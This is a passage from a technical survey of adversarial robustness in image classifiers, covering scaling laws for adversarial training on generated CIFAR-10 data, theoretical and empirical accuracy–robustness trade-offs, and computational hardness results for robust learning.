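The 2021 and 2023 networks are the same size, but the 2023 network is 4.6 points better and was trained on no more images. Most of that difference probably comes from better images. Network design also plays a part. Peng and colleagues (2023) raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07% by changing the architecture.

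Later leaderboard entries may have passed 73.71%, but that figure is still well above the 27% to 64% that the CIFAR-10 networks compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the range is 16% to 54%.

The image generators learned from CIFAR-10 itself, so everything they produce comes from the same 50,000 training images, apart from random numbers and whatever knowledge went into the generators' design. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy. The original training set must therefore have held enough information for at least that much robustness, though plain adversarial training did not extract it.

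Experiments with generated images show that part of the 50-point gap of 2018, which had looked like a shortage of data, came from a weakness of the learning algorithm. Generating images from a fixed sample and training on them is a better way to learn from that sample, just as a better learning rule in the Gaussian model cut the robust risk from 85% to 0.9% on the same 18 examples. The photographs that Carmon and colleagues used added information from outside the dataset, so their experiment supports a somewhat different conclusion, that a larger sample helps.

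### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on datasets of 5 to 100 million generated images from seven versions of three generators. Apart from rare exceptions, each network saw each image once, so it had no chance to overfit by repetition. They then fitted the formula

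loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E also depend on image quality, which they measured by how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones.

The experiment varied N and D separately, so the formula separates their effects. With good images, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make both the network and the dataset about three times as large. With images from the worst generator, the best split is to make the network about 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times, because poor images add less.

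By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many, on more images. It reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. Part of the larger network's error therefore still came from having too little data for its size.

Their record run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and used seven generated images for every real one. They predict that further scaling will help less and less, with robust accuracy levelling off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as the record run. They estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

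The compute estimate is a strong argument against relying on scale alone. The 90% ceiling is less certain because it depends on including a constant E in the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler law without the constant. For images from one generator, the simpler law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, but under the formula with the constant, the loss can never fall below 0.56. Both laws fit the training runs reasonably well, so the runs alone don't determine whether a ceiling exists or where it lies. Both also describe one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different limit.

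### People on the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues support their predicted ceiling by comparing it with human accuracy. AutoAttack fooled their record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions, and the people got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would also get right the 7,371 images that the network did, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the ceiling. GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31% under the same assumption.

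Some of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants recognized the labelled class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like a deer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

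The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The only participants were three members of the research team, and they saw images designed to fool a network. An attack designed for people could have lowered their score. Some of their errors were also unrelated to the attack, since they misclassified at least one in ten of the unaltered versions.

Classifiers could in principle make fewer errors than humans on perturbed images, since the computed lower bound on robust error for the CIFAR-10 training images is zero at a perturbation size of 8/255. For example, a classifier could recognize a perturbed horse photograph that looks like a deer, because no deer photograph in the dataset is close enough to produce the same image.

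The human study does show that the benchmark sometimes scores a wrong answer as correct. The original-label convention assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows, but an attack on a robust network did alter it for about 7% of the test images. Some of the remaining 26% error therefore comes from the test itself, and neither more data nor a better network should be expected to remove that part.

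### ImageNet and the problem of confounding

ImageNet has more than a million training photographs, and networks trained on it use larger images than those trained on CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on about a billion web images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet was about 11 percentage points higher than the previous best. Scale clearly helps beyond CIFAR-10, but this record, like most, came from combining a larger network, more data and more computation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the additional images.

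Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, show that such comparisons can be misleading. They tested 36 published image classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They shifted colours, added corruptions, covered images with geometric patterns and used artistic versions of the objects, rather than making the usual small perturbations. They measured how often a change made a classifier fail on an image it had classified correctly.

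Across these models, ten times more training data was associated with a failure rate 3.16 points lower. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues included model size in the fit, the reduction associated with ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while a tenfold larger model was associated with a reduction of 12.5 points. Over the full range, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the estimate for data implies a reduction of about 13 points without model size in the fit and only 2 points with it.

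The quality of the data also mattered. The model with the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two other models did almost as well after training on about 155 times as many images.

These numbers don't apply directly to the limit of 8/255. Zimmerli and colleagues did not use attacks that search for the worst small change, and they compared finished models that differ in many other ways. Bartoldson and colleagues' controlled runs are better evidence about adversarial training. In those runs, the error terms for data and model size shrink at similar rates, so both matter.

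### Sixty-six million examples without robust training

More data does not make a classifier robust if training includes no altered inputs. Kindermans and Staats (2022) demonstrated this in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial task with a practically unlimited supply of correctly labelled examples. A program draws a random curve in a 60 × 60 pixel image, and the network has to predict whether the curve crosses itself.

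Accuracy on new curves rose from 89.35% with about 33,000 training images to 97.95% with 2 million and 98.75% with 66 million. But an attack that changed the pixels by a Euclidean distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced the accuracy of the classifier trained on 66 million images to 12.86%.

The program never draws the images that this attack produces. Kindermans and Staats checked this by attacking the curve instead of the pixels. They changed the numbers that define its shape, redrew it, and recomputed the correct label. Accuracy under this second attack stayed at 94.8% or higher. A sample of any size contains no direct information about inputs that the distribution never produces, so ordinary training does not constrain the network's answers on those inputs, even though robust risk counts them.

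Adding random noise to the pixels of the training images raised accuracy under the same attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The noise was about 32 times as large as the attack, so the training images now covered the region where the attacked images lay. The remaining errors were mostly on curves that people also found difficult.

Here a large sample and a suitable training method together gave good robustness, which supports the view that robust classifiers exist and can be learned. The solution may not extend to photographs. On images of 120 × 120 pixels, with the same change per pixel, accuracy under attack was 88.52%, lower than on the small images. Kindermans and Staats expect the amount of data needed to grow with resolution, and say that noise had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

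### When more data makes things worse

If some training labels are wrong and the learner fits all of them, a larger sample can increase robust error. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) studies classifiers that interpolate, meaning that they give every training example its recorded label. Such a classifier can still have nearly the lowest possible standard risk. The paper constructs one that takes a weighted vote of nearby examples, where an example's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. A mislabelled example then determines the prediction only in a tiny region around it.

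As the sample grows, the misclassified regions become smaller in total but more numerous. Belkin and colleagues prove that if every input has some chance of a wrong label, then for any fixed distance, a large enough sample almost certainly puts a misclassified point within that distance of every input.

For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label is always plus, and 1% of training labels are wrongly minus. The adversary can move an input by 0.01.

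| Training examples | Mislabelled, on average | Inputs within reach of a mislabelled example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

The standard risk can stay near its minimum throughout, while the robust risk climbs to nearly 100%.

CIFAR-10 is probably far from this regime. Even its closest training images with different labels are about seven times the usual perturbation limit apart, so hardly any image lies within that limit of a mislabelled one. Filling a space of thousands of dimensions this densely would take an astronomical number of examples. Wrong labels could still reduce robustness if a network extends them over larger regions than the theorem requires.

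The effect also depends on the learner. In the same example, exact RERM benefits from more data. Once the examples are dense, fitting one mislabelled point robustly would cause robust errors on all the correctly labelled points around it, so RERM misclassifies the mislabelled point and predicts plus everywhere. Its robust risk is then 1% when wrong labels count as errors, while the interpolating classifier fails on almost every input.

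## The trade-off between accuracy and robustness with limited and unlimited data

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design against pixel changes of several sizes and tested each one against changes of the size it was trained on.

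| Perturbation limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Mixing unaltered images into the training at 8/255 recovered about five points of standard accuracy and cost about four points of robust accuracy.

If the most accurate classifier for a distribution is fragile, a learner must give up some accuracy for robustness however much data it has. If one classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust, the loss in accuracy comes from failing to find it, and more data may help. The adversarial Bayes risk can be high even when there is no trade-off. In the first toy problem, no classifier gets below 10% robust risk, but the threshold at 0.5 minimizes both standard and robust risk.

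### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which the trade-off persists even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is y·η plus standard normal noise, where η is small. The adversary can change every feature by up to 2η.

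Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 for the plus class and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time. The adversary can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean to −0.03 and cuts the accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

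No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, the weak features of a plus example look exactly like those of a minus example. An attacked plus example whose first feature is right is therefore indistinguishable from an unaltered minus example whose first feature is wrong, and a classifier that gets one of them right gets the other wrong. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose first feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. Then

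standard risk δ = p·a + (1 − p)·b

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)·a + p·b

Since p is at least 1/2, comparing the two lines gives

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed standard accuracy, 1 − δ, and the two limits meet at δ = 5%. The adversarial Bayes risk is therefore exactly 5%, and reaching it lowers standard accuracy by nearly five points, even when the distribution is known.

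The classifier the learner gets then depends on the training objective. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine (a kind of linear classifier) that minimizes the expected standard loss has over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. If it minimizes the expected robust loss instead, its standard and robust accuracy are both p.

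Measured distances between classes would not reveal this trade-off. Two random points from the worked example typically differ by more than 5 in some feature, but two points conflict only if they differ by at most 0.12 in every feature. The lowest achievable robust error on any realistic training set would therefore be zero. For the same reason, the wide separation measured between image classes does not rule out a trade-off of this kind for photographs.

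### A general condition

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a bound that needs no special features. Let S(h) be the probability that the adversary can change the prediction of h. For every classifier and every distribution,

R(h) + R_U(h) ≥ S(h)

If h gives two different answers within a perturbation set, at least one of them is wrong. When U(x) contains x, R_U(h) alone is therefore at least S(h), so for error rates the bound on the sum is looser than it could be.

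A population trade-off follows if every classifier with nearly the lowest standard risk has a large S. Whether this is true depends on the distribution and cannot be determined from the bound. In the earlier example with minus inputs from 0 to 0.4 and plus inputs from 0.6 to 1, the threshold at 0.5 makes no errors and no move of less than 0.1 changes its predictions, so robustness to such moves does not reduce accuracy.

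Bahmani's bound also covers regression, where the loss is half the squared error. The standard and robust risks then add up to at least a sixth of the average squared change that the adversary can cause in the prediction. Suppose the correct output is 10x plus noise of variance 1, and the adversary can move x by 1. The predictor 10x has the lowest possible standard risk, 0.5, but the adversary can change its output by 10. The two risks therefore add up to at least 100/6, or about 16.7, so the robust risk is at least about 16.2. A flatter predictor would be less sensitive to the attack but would fit the unaltered data worse.

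For two Gaussian classes and a Euclidean limit, the trade-off depends on the shape of the noise. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best weights for both objectives. With class centre μ and noise covariance Σ, they are

- without an adversary: Σ⁻¹μ
- with an adversary: (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the perturbation limit

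If the noise is equal in all directions, both formulas give the same direction and there is no trade-off. Otherwise, robust training can reduce standard accuracy even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose the plus class has its centre at (2, 0.3), with a noise level of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The second coordinate is the better predictor because it has so little noise, but a small shift can erase its signal. Against an adversary that can move a point by up to about 1.04, the two optimal classifiers perform as follows.

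| Classifier | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0.02% | almost 100% |
| Best with an adversary | 1.8% | 16% |

### Predictive but fragile features in photographs

These models are relevant to photographs only if photographs contain something like the weak features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such features. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates positively with the label, and robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst permitted perturbation.

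Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it almost the same representation as the original. The new image kept the original's label. They then trained a fresh network on the new images, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a network trained without attacks in place of the adversarially trained one.

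| Training | Unaltered test images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Attack sizes are Euclidean distances. Ordinary training gave considerable robustness when the dataset contained mainly the features the robust network used, so vulnerability to attacks depends on the data as well as the training method.

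The second experiment used only fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each image slightly, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it as that class. The labels would look wrong to a person, who might see a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

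| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues argue against explaining adversarial examples as overfitting to a finite sample. If the perturbations exploited chance patterns in the training set, a network trained on them would learn nothing useful about new images and would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing.

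Some robust features might have leaked into the version with random labels, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect from such leakage. Leakage cannot explain the last row, because robust features there point to the wrong class and would lower the score. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing that generalizes.

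The experiments are strong evidence that ordinary training uses predictive features even when they are fragile, since minimizing standard risk does not penalize fragility. The experiments do not show that minimizing robust risk must fail, and the adversarially trained network in the first table kept 70.9% accuracy under the stronger attack.

Fragile features can exist without any trade-off. If p = 1 in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the first feature is always right, and a classifier that uses it alone is perfectly accurate and robust. The weak features are still as predictive as they are when p < 1. A learner with unlimited data that uses the plain average as its weights would have 99.96% standard accuracy but 0.4% robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there are cases like this, in which only robust training finds the classifier that is both accurate and robust.

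Their account also fits the sample-size explanation of Schmidt and colleagues. A robust learner discards the fragile features, so it gets less information from each image and should need more images.

### A loss that disappears with more data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, constructed a regression task in which robust training reduces accuracy only when the training sample is small. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly above or below a whole number. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the true function is a staircase. The adversary can move an input between the three positions on its step, which never changes the correct output.

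With unlimited data, standard and robust training both learn the staircase, which is the true function. The staircase has the same loss with and without the adversary. Any other function has a robust loss at least as large as its standard loss, which is at least as large as the staircase's standard loss, so the staircase minimizes both losses.

With 40 examples, ordinary training fits a straight line through the whole numbers, which is right for almost all inputs. Robust training must also make the function flat around every training point, so its curve bends sharply and is wrong on steps that the sample missed. With 25,000 examples, the sample covers every step and robust training has the lower error. The learner's class of smooth curves includes the staircase, and the training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Robust training's higher error with 40 examples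 is therefore due to the small sample, rather than to the class of curves or the optimization.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain the effect using linear regression, with a learner that picks the weights with the smallest Euclidean length that fit the data. A small case shows how adding a correct example can do harm. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₃, the only training input is (0, 0, 1), and the adversary can change it to (1, 1, 0). The correct output is 1 for both inputs. Among new inputs, the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0, and the variance is 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂.

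| Training | Weights | Mean squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| With the altered example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 |

The altered example shows only that the first two weights add up to 1. The learner splits the total evenly to keep the weights small, so it gives weight to x₂, which is irrelevant and varies a lot. Enough examples to determine all three weights would remove the error.

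Robust self-training, the method that Carmon and colleagues used, removes the harm without more labels. It requires the predictor to give the same output on an input and its altered versions, and otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the ordinary predictor on unlabelled inputs. Those inputs show that errors in the second weight cause large prediction errors. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting predictor never has a higher standard error than the ordinary one, and its robust error equals its standard error.

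On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training raised standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training had 95.2% standard accuracy on the original images and 96.4% with the same unlabelled images added. Between networks trained on the same images, the loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training therefore fell from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. For rotations and shifts of the image, robust training caused no loss even without the unlabelled images, with 95.0% standard accuracy compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

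### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very few examples, adversarial training can make a classifier less robust. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a distribution on which some classifier has perfect robust accuracy. The first coordinate is r/2 for the plus class and −r/2 for the minus class, and the other d − 1 coordinates are noise. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2. With fewer than d − 1 examples, the robust risk of the maximum-margin classifier rises steadily with the perturbation size used in training.

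Suppose r = 12, d = 1,000, the noise has variance 1, the learner has 50 examples, and the adversary can move the first coordinate by 4.5. The first coordinate separates the training examples with a margin of 6. The noise coordinates also separate them by chance, with a margin of about 4.4, because 50 points in so many dimensions are easy to separate. Ordinary training weights the first coordinate and the noise in proportion to these margins, and the resulting classifier has a robust risk of about 2%. Adversarial training shifts every example 4.5 toward the boundary, which cuts the first coordinate's margin to 1.5. The classifier then relies mostly on noise, and its robust risk is about 30%. With 500 examples, the margin from noise shrinks to about 1, and the robust risk after adversarial training falls below 2%.

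Clarysse and colleagues saw the same pattern with visible attacks aimed at the object in the image. On photographs of land birds and water birds, where the adversary could brighten or darken the bird, adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than about 200 training images and raised it with more. With 20 images, it made predictions slightly more stable under attack, but the increase in standard error outweighed this gain. Attacks that placed a 2 × 2 black mask on CIFAR-10 images gave a similar crossover.

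Early stopping did not prevent this effect, so the effect differs from robust overfitting. The result applies to attacks that concentrate on the informative part of the input. The usual attacks instead spread small pixel changes over the whole image, and adversarial training clearly helps against them on full datasets.

### How the gap changes with sample size

As training data grows, the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust models can widen for a long time before it closes. Chen, Min and colleagues (*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, 2020) prove this for two Gaussian classes, but they use a linear loss, so their gap is a difference in average score, not error rate.

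Consider a single feature with mean 1 for the plus class, mean −1 for the minus class and noise of standard deviation 2. The learner averages the training examples, each multiplied by its label, and chooses a weight between −1 and 1. Ordinary training picks 1 or −1 according to the sign of the average. Adversarial training does the same if the average is larger than ε in size, and otherwise sets the weight to 0. The expected gap is then:

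| Examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.99 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

With few examples, ordinary training often gets the sign wrong, so it gains little over a weight of 0. More data improves its guess, while the robust learner still often ignores the feature, and the gap grows. If ε is below the feature's mean, the average eventually stays above ε and the gap closes. If ε is above the mean, the robust learner ends up always ignoring the feature, and the gap grows toward a permanent value of 1. (The printed formula for this limit gives 2.)

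In the middle column, the gap hardly changes between 16 and 1,000 examples, so experimenters who test only that range could mistake it for a permanent trade-off.

### Telling the two kinds apart

To test whether the trade-off comes from limited data or from the distribution itself, researchers could train pairs of networks with the same design, one ordinary and one robust, on increasingly large samples from the same source. If the accuracy gap between them shrinks toward zero, that suggests limited data is the cause. If the gap levels off, it could come from the distribution, but also from a network that is too small or training that stops too early, so the researchers would have to vary network size and training time as well. Artificial data with a known labelling rule would make the results easier to interpret, because the best standard and robust classifiers could then be calculated.

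Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) ran part of this experiment on CIFAR-10, with 1,250 to 50,000 images and perturbation limits of 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in standard accuracy shrank as the sample grew. Their networks classified all unaltered training images correctly, and in most cases over 98% of the attacked ones, so neither network size nor failure to fit the training data explains the gap. They extrapolate that it would close with more data, but the middle column above shows how uncertain that is.

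Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving standard accuracy on small samples, most clearly on MNIST, and reducing it on large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to unfinished training. With different starting weights, adversarial training converged faster and did not reduce standard accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the two reports may cover different ranges of sample size. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the robust network could be slightly more accurate with about 100 images, so the gap may first widen and then narrow as the sample grows, as it does for ε = 0.5.

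### The accuracy gap in recent models

*VanillaBench* compares the standard accuracy of 186 published robust models with that of ordinary ones. For robust models with a published ordinary result for exactly the same architecture, the mean losses are:

| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | 7.9 points |
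| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | 14.0 points |

CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so its larger loss of accuracy fits the explanation that limited data causes the trade-off. Its classes are also harder to tell apart, which could have the same effect.

Robust models now lose less standard accuracy than they used to. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mean standard accuracy of new robust models was 12.4 points below the best ordinary model in 2019 and 8.1 points below in 2024. The most robust model in the benchmark's tables has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, although one of the benchmark's figure captions gives a maximum of 64%. On ImageNet, the gap in standard accuracy fell from 25.0 to 13.7 points. The benchmark lists 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models as using no extra training data, so most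 of that improvement probably came from better networks and training methods. The improvement would have been impossible if the data distribution had made the whole earlier loss unavoidable.

Robust training still often trades standard accuracy for robust accuracy, or the reverse. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), giving unaltered CIFAR-10 images more weight in training raised the standard accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, the same change raised standard accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and robust accuracy from 43.45% to 44.85%. The smaller network had not yet reached the point where improving one accuracy required lowering the other.

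## When the data suffice but a robust classifier is hard to find

A learner may have enough examples to identify a robust classifier and still fail to find it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known learning algorithms produce vulnerable classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
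3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The geometric theorems support the claim that no robust classifier exists, and the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues supports the claim that there is too little data to learn one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argued in a May 2018 preprint, which later added Lee as a coauthor, that the obstacle is a shortage of computation. When robust risk is split into four parts, the computation term includes both a shortage of computation and a poor algorithm.

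### Exhaustive search needs few examples

Bubeck and colleagues give a counting argument that data need not be the obstacle to robust learning. Suppose the learner has a list of N classifiers, one of which has zero robust risk. It discards every classifier that the adversary can fool on at least one training example. A classifier with a robust risk above 1% survives n examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that any such classifier survives is at most N · 0.99ⁿ. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 69,400 examples bring this bound below 1%. But the learner would have to check a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers, a number with 302 digits.

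The general theorem allows the best classifier to have some robust risk δ. Getting within δ′ of that risk takes on the order of (δ + δ′)/δ′² · log N examples. If the possible data distributions form a continuous family, N can be the size of a finite list that approximates all of them. For data that resemble the output of a neural generator with m weights and ℓ layers, log N is about m·ℓ times a logarithm.

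This argument shows that exponentially many examples are not needed, but the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set may still be too few. A generator with a million weights and ten layers gives m·ℓ = 10 million, which is 200 times the size of that set. Bubeck and colleagues note that their method would learn the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues from about d examples, which is consistent with the √d examples that Schmidt and colleagues showed to be necessary.

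### A signal in hidden directions

Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task in which finding a robust classifier is the hard part. They prove this for statistical query algorithms. Each query returns the average of some function over the data distribution, correct to within τ, and the algorithm has no access to individual examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent can all work this way.

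In a small version of the construction, the two classes differ only along one random direction in d-dimensional space. Along it, minus examples take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. Plus examples take the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. In all perpendicular directions, both classes are standard normal noise.

Anyone who knows the direction can tell the classes apart, even if the adversary moves inputs by 0.36. But the mean, variance and third moment are the same for both classes in every direction, and the same as for pure noise, so a learner that measures only these quantities cannot find the direction. It would need at least fourth moments, which differ. The full construction matches many more moments and uses several hidden directions, which moves the classes farther apart.

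Bubeck and colleagues finally add one coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can predict the label from this coordinate, so ordinary learning is easy. An adversary who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase the difference between the classes in this coordinate, and the learner then has to find the hidden directions.

Exhaustive search finds a robust classifier from on the order of d examples. A statistical query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are exponentially precise. Estimating averages that precisely from a sample would take exponentially many examples, so the learner in this theorem already has more accurate statistics than anyone could collect, and more data would not help it.

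The robust classifier tolerates only fairly small perturbations, of order (log d)^0.49, while a typical input has length of order √d. Ignoring constants, these are about 3 and 100 when d = 10,000.

The theorem does not cover nearest-neighbour classifiers, because they use individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect these classifiers to fail too, because the distances from an input to the examples have almost the same distribution whichever class the examples come from. They add that the only known problems where an efficient algorithm beats an exponential lower bound of this kind involve linear equations over finite fields.

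### A signal behind a cryptographic key

For a different task, no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier if an unproved assumption holds. The task uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one.

Suppose one class consists of 1,000-bit strings that a pseudorandom generator produces from 500-bit seeds, and the other consists of random 1,000-bit strings. The generator has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random string has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being within 100 bit flips of any output. A classifier that labels a string "generated" whenever it is within 50 flips of an output is therefore almost perfect against an adversary who can flip 50 bits. However, no efficient classifier can do much better than guessing, even without an attack.

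In this version, no efficient robust classifier exists. One probably does exist for photographs, since people recognize them quickly. Bubeck and colleagues therefore switch to a generator with a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone who knows the factors can classify robustly and efficiently. The examples determine the key once there are about as many of them as the key has bits, but an efficient algorithm for learning a robust classifier from them would refute a standard cryptographic assumption. An extra coordinate that reveals the label again makes ordinary learning easy.

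This key-based task first appeared in Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. Its robust classifier tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs, far larger than in the task with hidden directions. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan found that, because each input includes the generator's seed, an adversary who corrupts the seed may prevent even someone with the key from classifying efficiently. Applying an error-correcting code to the inputs fixes this problem.

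*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs further tasks in which robust classifiers exist but no efficient one does. In one of them, an efficient algorithm can learn to generate fresh labelled examples from the training set. Generated data helped on CIFAR-10, but it would be useless for this task because no efficient classifier can be robust on it. According to the paper, if robust learning is hard for such a task, the task can be used to build new cryptography.

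All of these tasks are artificial. Their designers deliberately hid the robust signal, and in the tasks that are easy to learn without an adversary, they also added an obvious but fragile one. Bubeck and colleagues regard whether robust classifiers are hard to find for natural distributions as the most important open question, and point out that nobody agrees on what the natural distribution of images is.

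Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that classifying photographs robustly is easier than the key-based task. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above chance, while an efficient learner's robust accuracy on the key-based task stays close to chance however much data it gets. Scaling estimates by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that computation could still limit further progress on CIFAR-10.

### Robust classifiers can need more parameters

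A network may also be too small to be robust. Suppose there are 10,000 training points in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and at right angles to all the others, with half labelled plus and half minus. A linear classifier can label every point correctly, but at least one point must lie within distance 1 of its boundary.

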